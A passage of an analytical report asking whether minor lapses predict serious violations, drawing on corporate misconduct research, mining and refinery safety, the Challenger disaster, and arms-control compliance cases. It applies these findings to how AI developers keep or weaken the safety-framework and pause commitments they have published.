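Pressure to hit a target also links otherwise dissimilar offences. *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021) studied wage theft, in which a company fails to pay workers what it owes them, for instance by under-recording their overtime, using 16,692 annual observations of American public companies from 2004 to 2015. Wage theft was more common in years when a company just met or beat its earnings target, and became more common when executives' personal liability for it fell. An earlier account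 of research on the same question, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019), suggests that this is because underpaying staff saves money at once, whereas other violations may take longer to improve the accounts.

Raghunandan found that undetected wage theft tended to come before financial misconduct, and that companies became more likely to shift to financial misconduct once the authorities caught them stealing wages. Punishment for the lesser offence seems to have redirected the pressure behind it without removing it. An AI developer criticised for late safety reports might likewise publish the next one on time but cut effort somewhere less visible, such as the testing behind it, so an improved record after a scandal is weak evidence of reform.

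### How an honest overstatement becomes a deliberate one

Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, looked at how a serious violation grows out of a small error, rather than treating the earlier offence as a sign of what the company was already like. They examined 49 companies that had faced SEC enforcement over their accounts. In about a quarter of the cases, including Enron and Tyco, the misstatement met the legal standard for intent. In the others, the first misstatement reflected optimism and was not necessarily deliberate, but it made the company more likely to face a later choice between admitting the error and knowingly misstating its accounts.

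In a hypothetical example of this mechanism, a company earns $100 million a year, but its chief executive, sincerely expecting better, reports $110 million by counting sales that never arrive. The next year the company must write off the missing $10 million, so an honest report would show only $90 million. To report $110 million again, it has to invent $20 million, and the year after that $30 million. If earnings had risen to $120 million as the executive hoped, the company could have taken the write-off and still honestly reported $110 million.

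A developer's judgement that a model is below a capability threshold could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an optimistic team reads an ambiguous test result as safe and the company releases the model. If later tests suggest that the model was above the threshold, the company can't apply the rule properly to the next model without admitting that the last one should not have been on sale. This makes it harder to be honest, even though nobody acted in bad faith at the start.

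Schrand and Zechman found this pattern among companies that the SEC had caught. Their breakdown cannot show how many other companies made an equally optimistic first estimate and then got lucky or quietly corrected it. An observer would need to know that number to predict later violations from a first error.

### Offences nobody detected

These studies can count only the misconduct that somebody found. A first offence tends to attract regulators' attention, which makes later offences more likely to be caught and can exaggerate the link between the two. Suppose that 10% of companies with a record commit fraud, as do 10% of those without one, and that regulators catch 40% of the frauds in the first group and 10% in the second. Official figures would then show fraud at 4% of companies with a record and 1% of the rest, a fourfold difference caused entirely by closer scrutiny.

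Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, acknowledge this problem of scrutiny in their research on executives, and the finding about repeat offenders among financial advisers is just as exposed to it. The infidelity study is much less exposed, if at all. Its company data run from 2008 to 2014, before the hack, so neither investors nor regulators could have watched a company more closely because its chief executive was on the list. The predictor still worked while it was private, which is a good reason to think that scrutiny does not explain the whole pattern.

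Detection can also hide a real link between minor misconduct and later serious violations. If companies that are caught once move to offences that are harder to find, as the wage-theft results may indicate, their later records will understate their misconduct.

Scrutiny of AI developers is uneven in the same way. Critics who had caught xAI releasing a model without a safety report had good reason to read its next model card closely, and they may not have paid the same attention to companies that had drawn less criticism.

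### Whether the record belongs to the person or the company

Most of the strong results above concern individuals, and several of the studies tested whether misconduct spreads from a person to the organisation. Davidson and colleagues distinguished an executive's own inclination to commit fraud from loose management that lets other people commit fraud or make mistakes. They measured the inclination by the executive's legal infractions outside work, from traffic violations and drunk driving to domestic violence, and the loose management by whether the executive owned expensive cars, boats and houses.

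Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to be named by the SEC for fraud, but a chief executive's record did not predict fraud by other insiders or honest reporting errors. An executive's ownership of luxury goods predicted fraud by others and errors in the accounts, but not fraud by that executive. Both links grew stronger the longer the chief executive stayed. Over that time, companies with such executives also weakened their board's monitoring and tied more of executives' pay to the share price. The samples are small because background checks are expensive, and companies may choose executives who suit them, so the causes could run in either direction.

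Griffin and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They found 159 paying Ashley Madison users among other top executives, but having one made no difference to a company's infractions. If a dishonest culture explained their findings, companies with infractions should have had more users throughout senior management. Among financial advisers, an individual's own account predicted misconduct, but the firm's overall share of users did not.

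Leaders can nevertheless change a company. In the backdating study, misbehaviour was concentrated at companies that had hired their suspect chief executive from outside, and Biggerstaff and colleagues suggest that outsiders have more freedom to reshape a company's culture. In a doctoral dissertation using enforcement actions by more than 50 US federal agencies, Kutter also found that individual chief executives affect how often and how severely companies break rules. The effect was stronger for labour and environmental offences than for financial ones. Companies with more able chief executives committed more non-financial offences, which counts against the idea that such violations result mostly from incompetence.

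Organisational failures seem to be harder to predict than individual ones. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) revisited the earlier work on investment managers and found that the disclosure forms predicted fraud by rogue employees better than firm-wide fraud, though they predicted both. A string of minor violations may be a fair sign of the weak supervision that a rogue employee needs, but it is weaker evidence about the people at the top who must agree to firm-wide fraud. Accident statistics, which count events at plants and companies instead of tracking individuals, are a closer match for an organisation's routine lapses.

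### What a developer's missed report can borrow from this

A developer's missed safety report is a lapse by an organisation, and outsiders usually don't know who was responsible. It most resembles, of the predictors in these studies, the loose control that Davidson, Dey and Smith associated with errors and with fraud by subordinates. A missed report is therefore better evidence that the company will misjudge whether a model has reached a threshold than that its leaders will knowingly release a model they should withhold.

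A lapse is also weaker evidence when lapses are common. A likelihood ratio of 5 is possible for financial advisers because only about 7% of the well-behaved ones have a misconduct record. Among developers some shortfall is close to universal, as the White House scores showed, so knowing only that a company lapsed can change an estimate of its later conduct very little. A rarer failure, such as ignoring a numerical release condition, could be as informative as an adviser's record.

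The violations also differ in how easily they can be hidden. Most of the misconduct in these studies, like accounting fraud, was committed by people who expected nobody to find out. A developer that releases a model above its threshold may be able to hide its test results, but it cannot hide the release. The studies therefore apply best to the private part of the decision, when a few people decide what a test result means.

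A lapse would be more informative than a bare missed deadline if we knew whether commercial pressure caused it and whether the people who allowed it will still be in charge at a costly threshold. The pressure that led companies to underpay staff when earnings targets were close was also associated with misstated accounts, and developers face more of that pressure at a costly threshold. The personal predictors describe individuals, so much of that evidence no longer applies to a developer that has replaced its leadership.

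## Industrial disasters and the small safety lapses before them

Safety engineers have long claimed that small accidents at a workplace foretell large ones.

### Heinrich's triangle and a test on 27,446 mines

In work published in 1931, Herbert Heinrich concluded from insurance data that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody (*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*). Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. They often infer that accidents of every size have much the same causes, so a company that removes the causes of small accidents will also prevent large ones.

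Critics reply that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are not available. The safety writer Fred Manuele argues that serious injuries often come without warning from smaller ones, and researchers who studied medication errors found no fixed ratio. Even a correct ratio might not help anyone predict a disaster. If offices had nearly all the minor injuries and building sites nearly all the deaths, the totals could still form a triangle, but an office with many minor injuries would be no more likely than any other office to have a death.

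It therefore matters whether small accidents at a workplace predict a death there. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012, including mines that reported nothing in a given year. Mines must report injuries to a federal agency, along with certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as an unplanned roof fall. Only 574 of the mines, about 2%, had a death during that period.

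The table shows how much each additional event of a given kind multiplied the odds of a death at the same mine the next year.

| Event | Counted alone | After allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury that needed treatment but cost no days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
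| Dangerous event without injury (near miss) | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every kind of event predicted deaths when counted alone, but a mine that employs more people has more accidents of every kind. Once Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other events, the two most common kinds of injury barely predicted deaths. Of roughly 200,000 mine-years, 668 included a death, or about one in 300. (The paper also reports that 86.3% of years had no death, which does not fit its other figures.) For a mine at average risk, a disabling injury raises the chance of a death the next year from about one in 300 to about one in 220.

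Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio. They estimated that about 83 near misses match the effect of one disabling injury, but they got that figure by adding up increases of 8% per near miss. In their model the increases compound, so about 25 near misses are enough. When they regrouped injuries by working days lost, a triangle reappeared. After allowing for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a later death, while mines that lost 16 or fewer had no higher odds than mines that lost none. But they chose those cut-offs after trying several on the same data, which tends to make the result look stronger than it is.

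Other tests have reached similarly qualified conclusions. *Heinrich Revisited (2020)* used the same agency's records and concluded, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths in a later year. *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety (2018)* covered more than 50,000 companies in Chile. Its statistical test rejected the fixed ratio, but by so little that minor accidents remained a useful guide to a firm's overall safety.

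Near misses separated the mines best. In the year before a death, mines reported 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours worked, nearly seven times the 0.18 reported at other times. The rate of injuries that caused lost working days was only about twice as high. Roughly three-quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. A harmless rockfall differs from a fatal one mostly by luck, so it is better evidence of whether the roof will hold than an injury such as a sprained wrist.

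### What BP was counting at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and the liquid shot out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the disaster killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

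Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior BP executive that their rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". But releases of dangerous material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process-safety tasks that the refinery finished on time fell from 95% to 79% after BP stopped counting it towards bonuses in 2003.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and faulty alarms, which can kill many people at once. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling process hazards at its refineries.

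The federal workplace-safety agency similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rarer catastrophes. It fined BP $21 million after the explosion, a record for the agency but less than 1.5% of the losses.

The most revealing lapses were ones the site's managers had not noticed. In the previous five years, the liquid in the same tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these deviations, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

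Investigators were less sure about motive. The Baker Panel found too little information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs. The CSB was blunter, noting that BP had sought 25% budget cuts in 1999 and again in 2005 while much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair.

An AI developer's late safety report is more like a slip or a fall, because it is easy to count and has little direct connection to a catastrophe. A capability test that understates what a model can do is more like a leak. One example is Anthropic's 2024 evaluations, which left out basic prompting techniques. Outsiders can see when a report was published but can rarely judge the quality of a test, so most of the lapses they can count are the less informative kind.

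### A slide that needs no bad faith

An organisation can also drift towards disaster without breaking any of its rules. In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. NASA launched Challenger on 28 January 1986 at 36°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could stop the boosters' rubber O-rings from sealing in hot gas. Morton Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members.

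Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan chose to study the launch because it looked like ordinary misconduct, with managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. She changed her mind after reading the documents, and told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

In her account, engineers found damage to the seals after a flight, acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk before NASA flew again. Each review judged the new damage against what the previous review had accepted. Nobody compared the latest damage with what engineers would have tolerated in 1977, so NASA did not notice how far its standard had moved. If each review accepted 20% more damage than the last, ten reviews would raise the limit to about six times the original, although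 no single decision would look reckless.

Safe returns made the drift seem more justified than it was. Shuttles had flown 24 times without disaster before the Challenger disaster. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and called NASA's acceptance of this normalised deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it is not independent support for her theory. The theory also explains the years of growing tolerance better than the night before the Challenger launch,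 when managers heard a clear objection and overruled it.

A count of broken promises would have missed NASA's drift. It would also miss a developer that accepted a little more risk with each new model because it judged the model against the last one it had released without harm. Vaughan observes that such a long build-up gives people more chances to step in, but someone has to compare the latest decision with the original standard.

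### Four companies with a record

Critics often cite Massey Energy, PG&E, Volkswagen and Boeing as proof that companies that break small rules go on to break large ones. Some of these cases support the claim better than others.

Massey Energy is the strongest case. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had issued 515 citations and orders at the mine in 2009. In 48 cases they ordered miners out of part of the mine because of repeated serious violations that the company knew or should have known about, a rate nearly 19 times the national one. The earlier violations included poor ventilation and build-ups of coal dust, the hazards that made the explosion so deadly. The same chief executive was in charge during the violations and the explosion. Investigators later found that Massey had kept two sets of books, recording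 hazards internally but omitting them from the books that inspectors read. In 2011 Massey's new owner agreed to a $209 million settlement.

Records at PG&E, a Californian gas and electricity company, described a pipeline in San Bruno as seamless, but builders in 1956 had used short sections with defective welds. Engineers who trusted the records had no reason to look for bad seams. The pipe burst on 9 September 2010 and killed eight people. California's utility regulator fined PG&E $1.6 billion in 2015, and a jury convicted it the next year of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. In November 2018, while PG&E was on probation for those crimes, a worn hook on one of its old power lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The fine and probation had not made it maintain its power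 lines properly.

Volkswagen's history is weaker evidence than it seems that small lapses predict large ones. In 1974 the company paid $120,000 to settle a US Environmental Protection Agency complaint about switches that turned off pollution controls at certain temperatures. In 2015 the same agency revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. But the managers of 1974 had left by the time of the second violation, four decades later. In the early 1970s the agency had also objected to similar switches in cars made by Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota, so the first violation did little to distinguish Volkswagen from its rivals.

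At Boeing, the disasters came before the smaller lapses. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had misled regulators about the aircraft's flight-control software, and promised to improve its compliance. On 5 January 2024, two days before that agreement expired, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, though everybody survived. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel and left out four bolts when reinstalling it, and that Boeing had no record of the removal. The Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had broken its promise to run an effective compliance programme. Boeing therefore broke a fairly cheap promise while under a severe penalty and intense scrutiny, which suggests weak organisation at least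 as much as bad motives.

A company can also behave well in a crisis and badly afterwards. In 1982 somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary McNeil made the drug, recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide within days, at a cost of more than $100 million. Its chairman credited the company's written credo, which puts patients ahead of shareholders but doesn't say when to recall a product. The case had national attention and many customers had already stopped buying Tylenol, so even a self-interested company might have done the same. In 2009 McNeil had a much less visible problem with another painkiller, Motrin, and hired contractors to buy defective packets from shops without announcing a recall. In 2015 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $25 million over metal particles in children's medicines.

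### Choosing cases by their outcome

Except for Tylenol, these histories all start with a disaster or scandal and work backwards. Investigators who search hard enough will nearly always find earlier lapses, because almost every large organisation has some. After the Texas City explosion, the CSB reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, a more thorough search than any refinery gets without an explosion.

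Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies suffer a disaster and that investigators find earlier lapses at 18 of them. How well lapses predict disaster depends on how common they were at the other 980 companies, which investigations of the disasters don't show. If 800 of those companies also had lapses, the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 82%, or about 1.1, and a company with lapses has a 2.2% chance of disaster, barely more than the average of 2%. If only 196 had lapses, the ratio is 4.5 and the chance is 8.4%.

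A fair comparison group therefore includes companies with the same lapses and no disaster, and companies with neither. BP's five American refineries allow a small comparison. The Baker Panel found that workers and managers tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five, yet only Texas City had a disaster on this scale, so the presence of lapses alone could not have singled it out. Their severity might have, because by August 2004 Texas City accounted for more than 90% of that year's process-safety losses across all of BP's refineries, and it ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for equipment availability.

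Another approach is to start with companies that committed the same violation and see what each did next. In 1998 seven makers of diesel truck engines settled charges that they had designed engines to pass emissions tests and then pollute more on the road. One of them, Cummins, agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over similar claims about engines in pickup trucks. To estimate how often such repeats happen, a researcher would have to examine the other six just as carefully.

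Yorio and Moore avoided the problem by following every mine, whether or not anyone died there. An equivalent study of AI developers would list every company that publishes a safety framework, record its lapses before any of its models reaches a costly threshold, and then note what the company does, even if its decision attracts no attention. Even with 27,446 mines, Yorio and Moore could say only that a disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by between 1.05 and 1.82. About a dozen developers have published a framework, so comparing them could reveal only a very large difference.

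## Minor treaty violations and major defections in arms control

Arms control also has few cases, but it resembles the developers' situation more closely than mines or refineries do. Governments make written promises about dangerous technology, other governments watch whether they keep the small ones, and some of the promises eventually become very burdensome to keep.

### Innocent lapses or undemanding promises

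*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom break treaties deliberately. It traces most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, to governments that lack money or expertise, and to the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the ozone-damaging chemicals it limits. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help. Where reporting is not central to a treaty, Chayes and Chayes regard a missing report as a "technical" lapse.

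"On Compliance," by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, presents states' tendency to comply with treaties as a useful assumption, not a finding, because there is no sensible way to count compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that record.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that it reveals much. In their example, a school board member who supports cutting orchestra rehearsals finds that orchestras whose rehearsals were cut make no more mistakes at concerts than those that still rehearse. But the first group may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely negotiate treaties they expect to break constantly. Downs and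 colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway.

In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them together. The deeper the cut, the more each country gains by cheating, so the longer the retaliation the other must threaten to deter it. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate for ever sustains a cut of only about 37%.

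The early nuclear treaties fit this argument. SALT II, signed in 1979, required both superpowers to cut launchers but let them increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, roughly what they already planned. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and START, which cut warheads by about 40%, required much deeper cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as exceptions, because the cuts look deep relative to the plans of a Soviet political system that was disappearing.

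The two arguments are compatible, and both suggest that a state's record on small promises is weak evidence of how it will act when the stakes are high. The likelihood ratio of a small lapse is close to 1 if Chayes and Chayes are right that such lapses are usually innocent, or if Downs and colleagues are right that states keep most small promises because doing so requires almost no sacrifice. The reputation models gave a different reason for distrusting a clean record, since an insincere party deliberately keeps low-stakes promises.

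Downs and colleagues show that some violations are deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Two American aircraft carriers also displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, although the Americans relied on a disputed allowance for extra protection. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, but an observer who looked only at tonnage would have had little reason to single Japan out, because its rivals had also built oversized ships.

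### The cases

A minor violation here means a departure that leaves a treaty's central bargain intact. A major defection means abandoning that bargain, secretly or by openly withdrawing. Legal withdrawals count as major defections because they still leave the other parties without the restraint they relied on, which is what matters for a comparison with pause clauses.

| | Major defection | No major defection |
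|---|---|---|
| Others knew of a minor violation first | North Korea (plutonium discrepancy, 1992) | South Korea (enrichment in 2000, disclosed in 2004); Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty; Iran until 2018 (heavy water, 2016) |
| Others knew of no minor violation first | Iraq before 1991; Soviet biological weapons; Russia's 9M729 missile; United States and the Iran deal, 2018 | Probably many states, which case studies rarely cover |

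The table's proportions are uninformative because scholars study defections far more than uneventful compliance. The table can still refute the claim that minor conduct always predicts major conduct, since a clean record did not guarantee good conduct and a minor violation did not always lead to a major one.

### North and South Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, a small quantity from damaged reactor fuel. The IAEA (1993) told the Security Council that the declared plutonium did not match the declared waste, although the two should have matched if they came from the same operation. Samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but they could not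 show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The IAEA did not treat the mismatch itself as damning, and told the Council that such reports contain many errors, which closer investigation normally clears up. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that around the time of the declaration, a North Korean spokesman had promised to open even sites that the agreement did not cover. But when inspectors asked to take samples at two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, North Korea refused. Satellite pictures showed that one site had been covered with earth and planted with trees. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that North Korea called both sites military and later accused the agency of partiality and of relying on false information from a third country.

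North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June. In 1994 a deal with the United States froze its plutonium plants. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), that deal collapsed after American officials said North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2026 it remains outside the treaty with a growing arsenal.

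South Korea's violation looked at least as suspicious, because enrichment is a direct route to a bomb. In August 2004 its government told the IAEA (2004) that scientists at a state research institute had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, from the Nautilus Institute, gives the average enrichment as 10%. At that level, the sample would contain less than a millionth of the uranium-235 that the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. But the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that some of the uranium had been enriched to 77%, close to weapons grade.

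South Korea's government blamed the unreported experiments on scientists acting without its knowledge. The Nautilus analysis partly supports this account. According to the analysis, the institute did not tell its ministry until June 2004 and apparently thought the amount small enough to hide. The IAEA board (2004) called the failure to report a serious concern, but it also noted that the quantities were not significant, found no sign that the experiments had continued and welcomed South Korea's corrective steps. South Korea still has no nuclear weapons.

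How each government responded to questions separates these cases better than the size of the violation does. Suppose that one state in 50 is hiding a weapons programme, and that all of these states submit inconsistent reports, as do half of honest states. An inconsistent report then raises the probability of a hidden programme only from 2% to about 4%. If 80% of the hiding states and 2% of the honest ones then refuse inspectors access to a suspicious site, a refusal raises the probability to about 62%. These rates are invented, but the IAEA's remark that reporting errors are common suggests that an inconsistent report is weak evidence of a hidden programme.

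South Korea complicates this test because it had turned inspectors away several times before 2004. It disclosed the experiments while submitting its first declaration under a new agreement that gave the IAEA wider access, so better inspection may have prompted the disclosure as much as good faith did.

The same test applies to AI developers. If a company answers questions about a late report and shows outsiders the test results, those responses are better evidence of its intentions than the lateness. xAI's failure to acknowledge that its coding model had broken its own release condition is more relevant evidence than its late framework.

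### Defections without a minor warning

Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared and reported no diversion. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site they had been visiting. Iraq had left the programme out of its declarations, so the IAEA's checks of declared material did not cover it. Chayes and Chayes add that Iraq drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were among the best able to control such exports.

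The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme as the convention came into force. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility. The convention remains in force, still without routine inspections, and the United States accuses Russia in recent compliance reports of maintaining an offensive programme.

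Neither case has a recorded progression from small violations to large ones, but nobody was in a position to detect one. A lack of recorded violations is evidence of compliance only to the extent that inspections could have detected violations.

Russia's major arms control violation probably began before its minor ones. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia refused flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia from 2010, and in 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km. That year, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, later identified as the 9M729. According to Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, Russia had probably begun developing the missile by the mid-2000s. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the permitted range.

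Both treaties have since failed. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021. In August 2025 Russia also dropped its self-imposed moratorium on deploying the missiles that the INF Treaty had covered. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, had already stopped before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the only extension it allowed.

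### When the other side leaves

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, a political agreement rather than a treaty, limited Iran's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. In 2016 the IAEA twice found that Iran held more heavy water, which certain reactors need, than the 130 tonnes the deal envisaged. The larger excess was 0.9 tonnes. Iran treated the figure as an estimate of its needs, not a strict ceiling, and shipped the surplus abroad. This closely matches the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe.

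The IAEA continued to report that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. But President Donald Trump cited the heavy water in October 2017 as one of Iran's violations, and in May 2018 he withdrew the United States and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another 14 months, then began openly exceeding them, one step at a time. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The UN reinstated its sanctions in September 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and in October Iran declared the deal over.

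The ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, had a similar history. It required each country to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory. Chayes and Chayes recount that the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km inside its border, which was arguably legal, and then one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 km inside, which was a violation. Some observers thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to build the one at Krasnoyarsk, so this is the best example here of one lapse leading to a worse one. But the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach, agreed to remove the radar, and never built a nationwide defence. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences against other countries' missiles.

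In both agreements, the party with the best-known minor violations stayed and the other party left, so a count of the first party's lapses would have been a poor predictor of how the agreement would end.

### Violations compared with changes in interests

Of the five major defections in the table, only North Korea's followed a minor violation that others already knew about. Four arguably followed a visible change in the state's interests. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which gave Iraq a reason to move its nuclear work out of sight. President Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that the INF Treaty bound Russia while its neighbours built the missiles it banned. Trump campaigned against the Iran deal before taking office. North Korea lost Soviet backing around 1990, which explains its withdrawal better than it explains the original programme, since its plutonium-producing reactor had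 started operating in 1986. The Soviet biological weapons programme followed no obvious change, since the secret work overlapped with the treaty from the start.

Iran offers the cleanest comparison because the same state can be observed before and after it lost sanctions relief. Its minor excesses in 2016 led to nothing worse while the relief lasted, and it abandoned the main limits only after the relief ended.

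An interest in defecting doesn't always lead a state to defect. North Korea's bomb gave South Korea a strong reason to build its own, yet South Korea has stayed in the NPT under American protection. Interests also seem to predict defection better in hindsight, because someone who knows that a state defected can nearly always find an interest that explains it. Chayes and Chayes similarly argue that no calculation can show, without circular reasoning, whether a state kept its word only when that suited it. Counting only changes that were public beforehand reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

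On this evidence, changes in interests predicted defection better than minor violations did. Downs and colleagues reach a related conclusion about cooperation, that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. For an AI developer, comparable changes would be a rival's breakthrough, a looming shortage of money or a new chief executive.

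### Where companies resemble states

Like governments, AI developers can find that an old promise conflicts with their interests, and outsiders have few ways to punish them for breaking it. For years, American presidents sent Congress lists of alleged Soviet violations without seriously trying to leave the treaties. When North Korea refused inspections in 1993, the Security Council called on it to comply.

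According to Downs and colleagues, political leaders set penalties in trade agreements high enough to deter constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when an important industry demands protection. An AI developer has even more freedom because it writes its framework alone and can leave out penalties entirely.

That freedom also weakens the analogy. States must negotiate with partners who expect something in return and may resume building weapons if cheated. Most safety frameworks are one-sided promises, so a developer that breaks one does not release its rivals from any obligation. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, a pause clause is then a deep promise with no threat of retaliation to enforce it. A developer can also promise a pause without expecting to have to carry it out, much as some governments, according to Chayes and Chayes, sign human rights treaties to satisfy an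 audience.

Arms control and AI development also differ in what inspectors can detect. The IAEA can sample nuclear waste, and the physics of plutonium makes some lies detectable years later. A weak capability test leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to find. Embedded evaluators could reduce this difference, but Iraq shows the risk of inspecting only what the inspected party declares.

Developers are also easier to coerce than states. North Korea could expel the inspectors and leave the treaty, but a company that obstructs investigators can face prosecution, as PG&E did after the San Bruno explosion, and its most valuable staff can resign and work for a competitor.

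## How pause and withholding clauses were written and rewritten

A developer can publish a new version of its framework whenever it likes, whereas a state that wants to weaken a treaty must persuade its partners or withdraw. Developers' changes to their most demanding promises are therefore evidence of whether they would have kept them.

### How firmly developers promised to stop

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By their standard, a developer should state in advance which protections each level of danger requires, and commit to pausing development or deployment until it has them. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company matching the best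 of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions such as pausing, and left unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Several measured the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

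A company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise, so a clean record under such a clause is almost no evidence of its reliability. The scores rate only the documents, and a company with a vague clause might still pause. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### Anthropic's clause before 2026

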